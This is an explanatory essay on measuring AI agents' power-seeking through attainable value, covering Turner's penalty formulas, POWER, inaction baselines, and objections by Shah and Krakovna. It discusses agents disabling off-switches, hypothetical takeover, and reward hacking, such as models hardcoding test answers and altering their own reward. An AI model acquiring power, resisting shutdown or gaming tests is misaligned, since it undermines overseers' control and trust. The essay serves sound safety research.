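# Measuring instrumental resource acquisition by AI agents from their own attainable value

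## What attainable value is and why its growth might signal power-seeking

Instrumental resource acquisition is the gathering of money, computing power, permissions, credentials, tools or allies to pursue some further goal. People and firms do this all the time, as when a student saves for tuition or a company borrows to build a factory. AI safety researchers study the same behaviour in AI agents, which are AI systems that act in the world to pursue a goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes a version in which a person states an objective in ordinary language, a language model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and feeds back the results. Such an agent may need money or access to do its job, but it may also end up with far more of both than anyone intended. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022)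 argues that a very intelligent agent whose goals conflict with people's would probably resist correction.

One way to watch for resource acquisition by an AI agent is to list resources and count them. Another is to estimate how much the agent could achieve from its present situation and see whether the estimate rises. This quantity, called the agent's attainable value, is the expected total reward it could collect from a given situation, for a stated goal and level of skill. The definition uses standard concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards.

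### Agents, environments and value

The usual model of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, which are complete descriptions of the situation; actions; transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the present state and action; and a reward, a number that the agent receives at each step and that represents its goal. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as a bank balance or a working password. Acquiring a resource therefore means moving to a different state.

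A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k, where the discount rate γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step.

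The value of a policy π in a state s is the discounted total reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on:

Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s and acting by π

Here E stands for the average over everything chance might do, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards. The optimal value of s is the value of the best policy there is:

V\*(s) = the maximum of Vπ(s) over all policies π

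The action value Q\* applies to a single move. It is what the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ V\*(s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and s′ is the state that comes next. V\*(s) is then simply the largest Q\*(s, a) among the available actions. Attainable value covers both kinds of V: it equals V\* for an agent of perfect skill, and Vπ for an agent whose skill amounts to following π.

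Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each report it writes. It finishes one report a day on a small server and two on a large one. On any day it can either write or spend the whole day requesting the large server, and the request always succeeds. Let γ be 0.9. On the large server, the agent can write two reports a day forever, so V\* is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. On the small server, an agent that never asks collects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while an agent that asks at once gets nothing today and 20 from tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Asking at once is the best policy, so V\* on the small server is 18. Q\* there is 18 for asking today and 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2 for writing one more report first. The reward doesn't depend directly on the server, so the large server is valuable only because the agent can write more reports with it. It is worth more when the agent gives more weight to the future,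 and for any γ below 0.5 the best policy is never to ask.

### The instrumental convergence hypothesis

A faster server would help with most goals, not just report-writing. This idea underlies instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that some things are so widely useful that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. By a drive, he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

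In a 2008 talk that he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more games, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly against that goal. More space, time, free energy and matter would help it pursue chess more effectively, and its goal gives it no reason to care who loses them. Omohundro expected such a robot to break into other machines and copy itself unless its designers took great care.

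The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the hypothesis in its usual form in 2012. As Tarsney quotes him, a goal is convergent and instrumental if achieving it would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it.

On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Survival, knowledge and money all tend to increase power in this sense. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent can usually get much the same result by doing nothing, so survival generally adds options without removing any. Information that an agent gets without giving anything up works similarly, since the agent can always act as if it had not learned it. Money, energy and computing power raise the odds of success at whatever the agent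 attempts, although Tarsney concedes that "whatever" is quite an idealisation.

### From a list of resources to a rise in value

If resources matter because they let an agent achieve more, then acquiring them should raise its attainable value. The appeal of this approach is that nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as a resource. A list drawn up in advance would probably include cash and processors, but it might well omit a forgotten administrator account or a colleague who approves every request without reading it. It would also count things that are useless to the particular agent.

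The idea grew out of related work on how to stop a robot from damaging things its instructions don't mention. Turner proposed a method, attainable utility preservation, that rewards the agent for its task and penalises it for changing its ability to achieve other goals. In one experiment, the agent could reach its target by pushing a box irreversibly into a corner or by taking a slightly longer route. On the podcast AXRP, Turner pointed out that the designers did not have to write the box into the penalty. The other goals were random, yet preserving the agent's ability to pursue them still protected things people cared about. His informal explanation was that abilities rise and fall together. An agent that dies can do neither of two tasks, and one that gets a speed boost can probably do both better. The search for a formal explanation led to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), by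 Turner, Smith and colleagues.

Still, attainable value can rise without the agent acquiring any resources. In the textbook example, the agent that walks from 17 steps away from the reward to 15 steps away raises its attainable value from 0.84 to 0.86 just by doing its task. Progress toward one goal and a gain in general ability both raise attainable value. One can tell them apart only by looking at other goals as well, because the same two steps may take the agent farther from another reward.

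The change in V\* can also greatly understate a resource's importance if the agent could already have obtained it. When the report-writing agent gets its large server, its output doubles, but V\* rises only from 18 to 20, because an optimal agent on the small server could already have asked for the large one, and V\* included the result. More generally, along an optimal path, V\*(s) equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected V\* of the next state, so apart from discounting and the rewards it has just collected, a perfect planner's attainable value does not rise on average. If an agent's policy is instead to write reports and never ask, moving it to the large server raises its value under that policy from 10 to 20.

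Tarsney also relays a warning from the philosopher Gallow that if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is a tautology that power is useful. The same problem applies to attainable value. A state with more of it is by definition better for the stated goal, but this is not evidence that agents seek such states.

### Having, gaining and seeking power

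A measurement of attainable value might support any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the agent has more power than before. Suppose an administrator moves the report-writing agent to the large server overnight. Comparing the states before and after the move is enough to show that the agent can now do more, even though it did nothing to cause the change.

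A stronger claim is that the agent's own action increased its power. Supporting it requires comparing what followed from the action with what would have followed from some alternative. An agent has increased its power in this sense if it migrates to the large server because step four of its instructions tells it to.

The strongest claim is that the agent acted in order to increase its power. That would mean it filed the request because the large server would let it do more, and would not have filed it if the server were no faster. Only this claim, which is about the agent's reasons, describes power-seeking in the ordinary sense.

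The literature does not always distinguish the last two. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and formalise it as POWER, a normalised average of optimal value over many reward functions. One action "seeks" more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much of it. The definition refers to states, actions and transition probabilities but not to motives, so an agent that chose its actions by tossing a coin would count as seeking power whenever the toss selected such an action. This is a sound technical usage, but a reader who takes "seeks" in its everyday sense will wrongly infer that the agent wants power.

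Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a similar slide between two claims in Bostrom's statement. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He is a critic of the argument that AI agents will disempower humanity, but readers can accept his distinction without sharing his scepticism. Attainable value bears directly on Goal Realization, whereas establishing Goal Pursuit requires facts about what agents choose.

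Reasons are harder to determine than values, but it can be done. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) formally defines the intention with which an agent acts, relates it to instrumental goals, and shows how to use the definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour.

### What a measurer has to choose

Measuring an agent's gain requires several decisions, which are best made in a fixed order because each depends on the earlier ones.

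Attainable value depends on the goal it is measured against. An MDP comes with a reward function, but a language-model agent has a written instruction and whatever its training left behind, so the measurer must supply a reward function and defend it. An own-goal measure uses the goal the agent is actually pursuing, while a many-goal measure averages over a stated set of possible goals. Tarsney notes that the everyday concept of power can mean either the ability to get what you want or an ability that does not depend on what you want. Only the second helps to predict an agent whose goals are unknown, but he proves that without information about the agent's goals, many pairs of options cannot be ranked at all. Choosing the goal also involves choosing a discount rate, because the large server is worth nothing to an agent that cares only about today's report.

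Attainable value also depends on how skilled the agent is assumed to be. V\* is the value an agent could attain if it made no mistakes, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in high-dimensional environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. A password in an unread file raises V\* as soon as the file becomes readable, but it doesn't help an agent that would never open the file. Similarly, a second processor doesn't help software that cannot use it. Assuming perfect play makes sense if the worry is what someone could do from the agent's position. If the worry is what this agent would do, the measure should reflect its real abilities.

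One baseline for comparison is yesterday's state. Another is the inaction baseline, which is what the agent could attain had it done nothing at the step in question. The two give different answers whenever the world changes on its own. An agent that renews a lapsing software licence has no more than it had yesterday, but much more than if it had let the licence lapse. Doing nothing is also not always possible. On the AXRP podcast, Turner described an agent moving down a branching tree, where every turn closes off some options.

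The choice of estimator depends mostly on the number of states. If there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, value iteration computes V\* directly. It starts from any guess and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. *Reinforcement Learning* states that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 22 passes at γ = 0.9 and about 230 at γ = 0.99. But the number of states multiplies with every new feature of the world, so exact calculation soon becomes infeasible. An alternative is to run the agent many times from the same starting point and average its total discounted reward over these runs, called rollouts. The average is noisy, and it estimates the value of that agent's policy rather than V\*. A third option is to train a model to predict value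 from the state. This needs fewer complete runs, but the predictions can become badly wrong because the model learns partly from them. Some measures need no reward function, such as empowerment, which is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry about future states.

A reliable difference in attainable value between two states shows that an agent has more power in one of them. Comparing the agent's action with a suitable alternative shows whether that action produced the gain. Neither result shows whether the agent wanted the large server or was following step four of its instructions.

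## Measuring against the agent's own goal

The most direct way to tell how much an agent has gained is to measure its attainable value for the goal it is pursuing. In 2020 Turner proposed a penalty based on this idea to stop agents from gaining power. The penalty is subtracted from the agent's usual reward whenever an action makes the agent more able to earn that reward in future. Computing the penalty requires measuring the gain, and that measurement is useful whether or not anyone trains an agent with it.

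### The conjecture behind the proposal

Turner penalised power because of a hypothesis he published under his online name. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, TurnTrout (2020) proposed that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A catastrophe here is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want, as an asteroid strike would. A goal is unaligned if the best policies for it include some that people would not want.

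The conjecture follows from two claims. The first is that as long as people keep control over the future, they can still do reasonably well by their own standards, so nothing catastrophic has happened yet. The second is that an agent's only realistic incentive to take that control is that it would help the agent achieve its own goal. Turner allowed for exceptions. An agent might value harm for its own sake, or an AI might mismanage a power grid and trigger a nuclear war without gaining anything. He thought such cases were not the main reason to worry.

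Designers could prevent most catastrophes by removing the incentive to gain power, without specifying human values, if power-seeking is the reason whenever a goal without malice has a catastrophic optimal policy. Turner needs this stronger claim because the conjecture's wording doesn't quite support the conclusion, as a commenter pointed out. People teleported to the Moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen, but giving them oxygen would not save them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy defend a related thesis, that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment will tend to cause a catastrophe. They also note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting flawed objectives have been benign.

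The choice of goal comes from the same reasoning. If an agent would gain power to achieve its own goal, the measure should track its ability to achieve that goal.

### The formula and its revisions

Turner's earlier method, attainable utility preservation, already compared what an agent could attain after an action with what it could attain after doing nothing. It made the comparison for auxiliary goals, meaning goals other than the agent's task. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for taking action a in state s was

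λ × |Q\*aux(s, a) − Q\*aux(s, ∅)| / Q\*aux(s, ∅)

Here Q\*aux is the optimal action value for the auxiliary goal, and λ (lambda) is a weight the designer chooses. The division expresses the change as a fraction of what the agent could attain after doing nothing.

A constructed example illustrates what Turner changed. An agent has one machine and earns a reward of 1 for each step it runs the machine. It can instead spend a step buying a second machine, earning nothing during that step but 2 per step from then on. It can also do nothing and earn nothing. With a discount rate of 0.9, the arithmetic is the same as for the report-writing agent and its large server. Optimal value is 18 before the purchase and 20 after it, while running one machine forever is worth 10. Doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

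Turner first considered survival as the auxiliary goal, with a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is switched on. He thought this was a fairly good proxy for power, since an agent that accumulates resources or takes over the world is also more likely to survive. But a very capable agent might become much better at its own goal without any rise in its measured ability to survive. The second machine, for example, does nothing for the agent's survival, so the penalty for buying it is zero. Turner therefore replaced the auxiliary goal with the agent's own reward function, and Q\*aux became Q\*. The agent maximises its reward minus a penalty, which can never exceed the reward alone, so limiting its attainable value for the reward alone also limits what it can attain overall.

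The new version had an obvious fault. Q\* includes the reward for the present action, so the agent paid a penalty simply for doing its job. With two machines, it would pay 0.11λ on every step that it ran them, as much as it had paid to buy the second one. Turner removed the immediate reward and compared only the situations that follow:

G = E[V\*(next state after a)] − E[V\*(next state after ∅)]

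G is the simplest form of the own-goal measure. For the purchase, it is 20 − 18 = 2. For running the machines, it is 0, because the agent ends the step with the same machines as if it had been idle. The researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this change removes the penalty for any reward the agent can get within a single step, so the method is safe only if greedy pursuit of immediate reward is safe.

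Turner next changed the divisor. Dividing by Q\*(s, ∅) makes the penalty smaller as the agent becomes more powerful, and he thought the last gains were the ones to worry about. An agent might get from 50% to 90% of the maximum by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 90% to 99% probably involves taking power from people. So he divided instead by V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅), which is what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. If that loss is zero, doing nothing is already optimal and the agent does nothing.

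Finally, he stopped counting decreases. Penalising them had made sense when the aim was to preserve the agent's ability to do other things that people might want. A fall in its ability to achieve its own goal is not a sign of power-seeking, and cautious plans often involve one. The final penalty was

λ × max(G, 0) / (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅))

The table gives the penalty for several actions in the machine example, in multiples of λ. In the last column, an agent with two machines uses a step to get rid of one.

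| Version of the penalty | Buy second machine | Run one machine | Run two machines | Give up second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival as auxiliary goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own reward | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Immediate reward ignored | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Rescaled by cost of inaction | 1.11 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Only increases counted | 1.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the final formula, buying at once is worth 18 − 1.11λ and never buying is worth 10, so the agent still buys the machine unless λ exceeds 7.2.

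Turner tested the formula in a single small gridworld, where the agent could disable an off-switch before finishing its task. With the formula, the agent disabled the switch only at weights up to 0.125, while with the original auxiliary version it did so at weights up to 1. He left open whether the formula would encourage sensible behaviour in richer environments.

### Why the rise is so small

G is small for the second machine for the same reason that V\* rose so little with the large server: optimal value already included the purchase. On a deterministic path that the agent follows optimally, V\*(now) = r + γV\*(next), where r is the present reward. Rearranging gives

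V\*(next) − V\*(now) = ((1 − γ)V\*(now) − r) / γ

The term (1 − γ)V\*(now) is the constant reward per step that, if received forever, would be worth as much as acting optimally from now on. Optimal value rises when the present reward is below this rate and falls when it is above. For the purchase, the formula gives a rise of (0.1 × 18 − 0)/0.9 = 2.

The equation does not refer to resources. Attainable value rises under any plan that delays its reward, whether the agent spends the delay buying machines or walking across an empty room. The rise at each step is also small. If rewards are not negative, one step along an optimal path can increase the current value by at most 11% at γ = 0.9, and about 1% at γ = 0.99.

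The shortfall grows as the agent becomes more patient. At γ = 0.99, optimal value is 198 before the purchase and 200 after it, so the rise is still 2. But an agent that never buys gets only 100, so the advantage of buying has grown from 8 to 98. Comparing with inaction doesn't help, because an agent that idles for one step can still buy the machine on the next. In effect, G measures what the agent would lose by delaying the purchase one step.

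Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with Turner, raised this problem in general terms. He argued that if the world is deterministic and the agent plans perfectly, nothing it does will change its beliefs about how much reward it can get. Turner agreed and extended the point to worlds that involve chance, where the change averages out to zero. He wrote that, in a sense, the agent "always had" the power and onlookers only come to realise it. He became more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power".

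Turner also suggested that when people judge that someone has gained power, they may be thinking of opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and exploit. By that standard, a large sum of money would count as a gain even for a perfect planner. This amounts to replacing V\* with the value attainable at a stated, limited level of skill, such as that of the report-writing agent that never asks for the large server.

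### A penalty that ignores the size of the gain

Changing the divisor was meant to keep the penalty meaningful for powerful agents, but it removes most of the information in G. Suppose an action is the best one available and earns the same immediate reward as doing nothing. Then V\*(s) − Q\*(s, ∅) equals γG, and the penalty is λ/γ however large G is. Shah derived this for every step of an optimal path in a deterministic world where the reward depends only on the state and some action always beats doing nothing. He summed the penalties without discounting, which gave an infinite total. With discounting, the total is finite but still doesn't depend on how much power the agent gains.

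In the machine example, suppose the agent could buy enough machines in one step to make 1,000 a step afterwards. G would be 1,000 instead of 2, but the penalty would still be 1.11λ. An agent walking towards a reward receives the same penalty at each step. If it is three steps from a single reward of 1, the discounted reward is 0.73 and the discounted penalties total 3.01λ, so it won't start walking if λ is above 0.24. If λ is between 0.24 and 7.2, the penalty prevents the walk but not the purchase of the second machine. Preventing the larger purchase would require λ to be above 8,091.

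This is a serious problem for Turner's way of choosing λ. He proposed starting with a large weight and slowly reducing it until the agent did something reasonably helpful. For this to be safe, catastrophic plans must incur a much larger penalty than reasonable ones; he gave the example of a factor of ten. But in these cases the penalty depends on how many steps the plan takes, so a quick seizure of power would incur only a small penalty.

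Shah also tried a constant divisor. In a deterministic world where doing nothing leaves everything as it was, the penalty then works like subtracting a fixed multiple of V\* from the reward in each state, so the agent is penalized more for being in better states. He thought this was closer to satisficing, where an agent settles for a good enough result, than to measuring power. For measurement, it is better to report G unscaled, alongside V\*.

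### What counts as doing nothing

G depends on an inaction baseline, and there are several ways to define one. Turner's formulas use a stepwise baseline, which restarts from the agent's current state at every step. An alternative is to suppose the agent had done nothing since the beginning.

A stepwise baseline includes the effects of what the agent has already done. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, illustrated this with an example from the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens the door to leave a house, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the door is closed. From then on, doing nothing results in a broken vase, so closing the door counts as a change made by the agent. The same can happen with resources. If an agent signs up for a supply of computing power that renews automatically, a stepwise measure records a gain on the day it signs up and nothing afterwards,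 because keeping the supply takes no further action. The stepwise baseline is better for finding which action produced a gain, while comparing with inaction from the start is better for finding the agent's total gain.

Turner liked the stepwise baseline because it accounts for how the world responds to each of the agent's actions. If people would react to an action by correcting the agent or shutting it down, the comparison includes their reaction. He conceded that the baseline does not distinguish people's reactions from other environmental effects, such as wind.

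The measured gain also depends on how many steps the comparison covers. In another constructed case, the agent has one machine and cannot buy a second. Its operators will switch it off after five more steps unless it first spends a step disabling the switch. If it disables the switch now, its attainable value is 10. If it idles for a step, its attainable value is 9.27, because it can still run the machine for three steps and then disable the switch at the last moment. The gain in a one-step comparison is therefore only 0.73. In a five-step comparison where the agent idles after its first action, attainable value is 10 if that action disabled the switch and 0 if it didn't, so the gain is 10.

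Longer comparisons are not always more informative. As long as the second machine stays on sale, an agent that idles for five steps can still buy it on the sixth, so G stays at 2. Longer comparisons can also count effects that will never occur. Turner pointed out on AXRP that an agent may plan to open a door and close it behind itself, but a comparison in which it opens the door and then does nothing for ten minutes counts a vase that breaks because the door was left open.

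Some environments have no harmless way to do nothing. In 2020 Turner thought that even a randomly chosen action would serve as a baseline, as long as it did not systematically help the agent with its goal. A year later he was less sure what makes a baseline good. He suggested that in small worlds, where the main danger is breaking things, the default could be the policy that keeps the most options open, but he agreed that nobody would want this default in the real world. He also expected it to fail a test in which sushi on a conveyor belt will fall off the end if left alone. The agent should let the sushi fall, but a policy that keeps options open would stop it from falling.

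For a language-model agent, "doing nothing" could mean sending no command for one turn, ending the session, or waiting while a script it started earlier keeps running. These options can leave the agent with very different attainable values, so evaluators should state which one they use.

### The objections of Shah and Krakovna

Shah had a more basic objection. He did not know what it would mean to optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Optimising for a goal means acting over time to achieve it as well as possible, and most of those actions work by putting the agent in a better position to act later. The only others are those that advance the goal immediately. The closest interpretation he could find was that the agent should be greedy and short-sighted, which would make it useless.

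Turner replied with the example of a factory. An owner can tell a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month and threaten to fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner then described three agents. The first makes ten paperclips a day. The second also makes ten a day, but has taken over the planet and controls a conglomerate that could make millions. The third has taken over and does make millions. He thought the differences between these agents were natural, even if his equations had faults.

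Shah answered that the instruction made sense only because Turner had named the forbidden things, and that even then he was unsure what they covered. He asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a different steel that reduces the defect rate. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and said he still had an intuition that there was something there, but didn't offer a definition.

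The agent that controls the conglomerate but never uses it is a hard case for any measure based on the agent's own goal. Its optimal value may have risen very little, since a perfect planner could have taken over the planet from the start. Its value under its own policy has not risen at all, because it makes ten paperclips a day both before and after gaining control. The gain appears only if the measurer estimates what a competent but limited planner could do with what the agent now controls. This requires choosing a level of skill different from both perfect planning and the agent's own policy.

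Another reader asked how the penalised agent could do anything whose reward comes several steps later. In reply, Turner compared the intended effect to a walker who starts at 1,050 feet above sea level and may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. The agent was meant to carry out plans with roughly its current resources and be penalised heavily only for acquiring many more. He admitted that the final formula does not do this and that it penalises the agent for moving towards its objective.

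Krakovna objected on safety grounds that an agent's reward is usually not what people want, so limiting its ability to earn that reward does not obviously protect anyone. Turner answered with the conjecture that an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. He was thinking of superintelligent systems, which he expected to avoid minor damage as long as people had power over them. He agreed that the own-goal version was wrong for problems where the concern is damage the agent does while pursuing its goal.

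But Krakovna was not convinced that the conjecture holds, because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all be catastrophes without anyone taking over the world. She gave the example of an AI that develops new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. If the resulting pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, Turner's formula doesn't penalise the escape, but it would penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks. This seems a strong objection to using the formula as a general safeguard, since a low reading can't be treated as evidence that an action is safe. It is less of a problem for using the formula to measure power, because the textbooks make the AI more capable and the pandemic doesn't.

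The limited experimental evidence supports Krakovna's view of side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the auxiliary version in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. They also tried using the main reward as the auxiliary goal. The agent trained this way earned about as much reward and did about as much damage as one trained with no penalty, because changes in its attainable value did not correlate with side effects.

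An agent can also keep the measure low by restricting its own later options, a weakness Turner never resolved. By 2021 he had come to think that penalising gains for the agent's own goal was worse than penalising average gains over many goals, though he said on AXRP that some measure based on the main goal might still make sense. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) returned to preserving an agent's ability to carry out a range of future tasks.

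### Which goal is the agent's own?

All of these formulas take the reward function R as given. This is reasonable for a program that computes an optimal policy for a stated reward function, because R is what it maximises. For a language-model agent, the measurer could use as R the reward from its training, the score on its current task, or an aim inferred from its behaviour.

Turner later warned against the first of these. In a 2022 essay he argued that trained systems do not generally pursue reward, and he has since added a notice to the top of his earlier posts saying that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as goals. In the kind of training he had in mind, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If an agent gets a reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise trash and its tendency to pick it up, without necessarily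 making it care about the reward signal. Training also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a training maze is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red things earns as much reward as one that seeks the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise concludes that optimising a model for an objective does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective instead of some proxy.

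Whether reward is the optimization target is disputed. The writer Gwern argued to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* asked for proofs or experiments to settle how broad that range is. In 2025, Turner considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, partly because language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicted that reward-seeking would not arise spontaneously, and cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

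The task score is easier to work with, since the operator knows it and can often compute it. A gain measured against the score shows that an action helps with the assigned task, but not that the agent cares about the task or that the score captures what the operator wanted. For example, language models sometimes pass programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code, which raises the score without producing a working program.

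Different goals can produce the same behaviour, so an agent's goal cannot always be inferred from what it does. The standard technique for inferring it is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the agent's choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if an agent does not use the exponential discounting that γ represents, the technique cannot recover enough of the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. V\* is the value of that policy, so an own-goal measure built on the inferred reward may be wrong. The technique cannot recover the scale of the reward function either, because doubling every reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. It also doubles G, so readings of 2 for one agent and 4 for another may differ only because their rewards are scaled differently.

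Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid it could see in full. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent picked up the key and reached the goal in every run. In another version, there was no door, so the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When only one of two equally short routes had a key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without a key.

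The key helps the agent reach the goal square only when there is a door. An observer inferring the agent's goal from runs without a door might conclude that it also likes keys, and would then count picking one up as progress towards its goal. But the agent may instead have learned that keys are usually useful in such puzzles and failed to notice that this one wasn't. Arghal and colleagues caution that limited ability can look like the absence of a goal, and recommend examining a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

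The same doubt applies to the purchase of the second machine. If the agent's goal is output, G is 2. If it cares only about writing a tidy log that its graders will like, the machine adds nothing and G is 0. If it likes owning machines, G is positive again, but it is buying the machine as an end in itself.

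## Measuring against many possible goals

An evaluator who can't find out an agent's goal can instead measure how much the second machine would help with each of many possible goals and take the average. Turner and colleagues take this approach with POWER, which uses optimal value to measure how well an agent could achieve each goal.

Averaging over many goals also helps to separate power from progress toward a particular goal. Walking across an empty room brings an agent closer to some goals and farther from others, so the gains and losses largely cancel out. Acquiring a second machine helps with every goal that machines can serve, so that gain remains in the average.

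### From average value to POWER

Let D be a probability distribution over reward functions, each of which gives every state s a reward R(s). The average optimal value of s is the mean of V\*(s) when R comes from D. As a measure of power, this has two problems. V\*(s) includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer do anything about. The total also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights on successive rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues corrected both:

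POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. Without R(s), the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor at the front divides by this sum. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent would get from the next step on, across all goals, with nearer steps weighted more heavily.

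The example has a dead end and two rooms, none of which the agent can leave. In the dead end, the agent can only stay where it is. The right room has two spots, and the agent can stay at either. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay only at the one where it starts. If it visits the other, it has to come straight back. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

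In the dead end, the agent gets the same random reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. In the right room, it can settle at the better of two spots, and the larger of two such random rewards is 2/3 on average. In the left room, it can choose the better of two spots for the next step, which also averages 2/3, but whichever it chooses, it then returns to its starting spot, where the reward averages 1/2. These two averages alternate from then on, so POWER in the left room is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.588 at γ = 0.9.

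| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 5.0 | 50.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left room | 5.8 | 58.3 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Right room | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Average optimal value is about ten times larger at the higher discount rate, but POWER hardly changes. At γ = 0, the left room has as much POWER as the right room, because the agent gives no weight to having to go back later.

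Each extra option adds less to POWER than the one before. With uniform rewards, an agent that can settle in any of n places has a POWER of n/(n + 1), so the second place adds 0.167 and the tenth adds 0.009. The same rise in POWER can therefore reflect different numbers of new options.

Turner and colleagues only compare actions with each other and set no threshold above which an action counts as power-seeking. For example, entering the right room seeks more POWER than entering the dead end. However, the action that seeks more POWER is not always the one that most goals favour. An evaluator who wants an inaction baseline can compare an action with doing nothing.

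Comparing POWER before and after a single action is less informative. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can reliably move between two states in one step either way, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The same limit applies to a rise in POWER even if the agent can't go back, because optimal value already included the gain, which is also why the own-goal measure G was so small. POWER can fall sharply when an agent enters a dead end, but it can rise sharply only when the action's result was uncertain, as when an agent applies for a licence it had a one-in-ten chance of getting.

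### The ranking depends on the goals

The dead end has the lowest POWER with uniform rewards, but not with every distribution. If every goal in D gives a reward of 1 in the dead end and 0 elsewhere, the dead end has a POWER of 1 and both rooms have 0. Such a goal is plausible, since designers may want an agent to switch itself off when it has finished its work.

A few such goals are enough to change the ranking. In the constructed mixtures below, some goals reward only the dead end, and the rest have uniform rewards as before. The discount rate is 0.9.

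| Share of goals that reward only the dead end | Dead end | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| One in seven | 0.571 | 0.504 | 0.571 |
| One in four | 0.625 | 0.441 | 0.500 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 0 |

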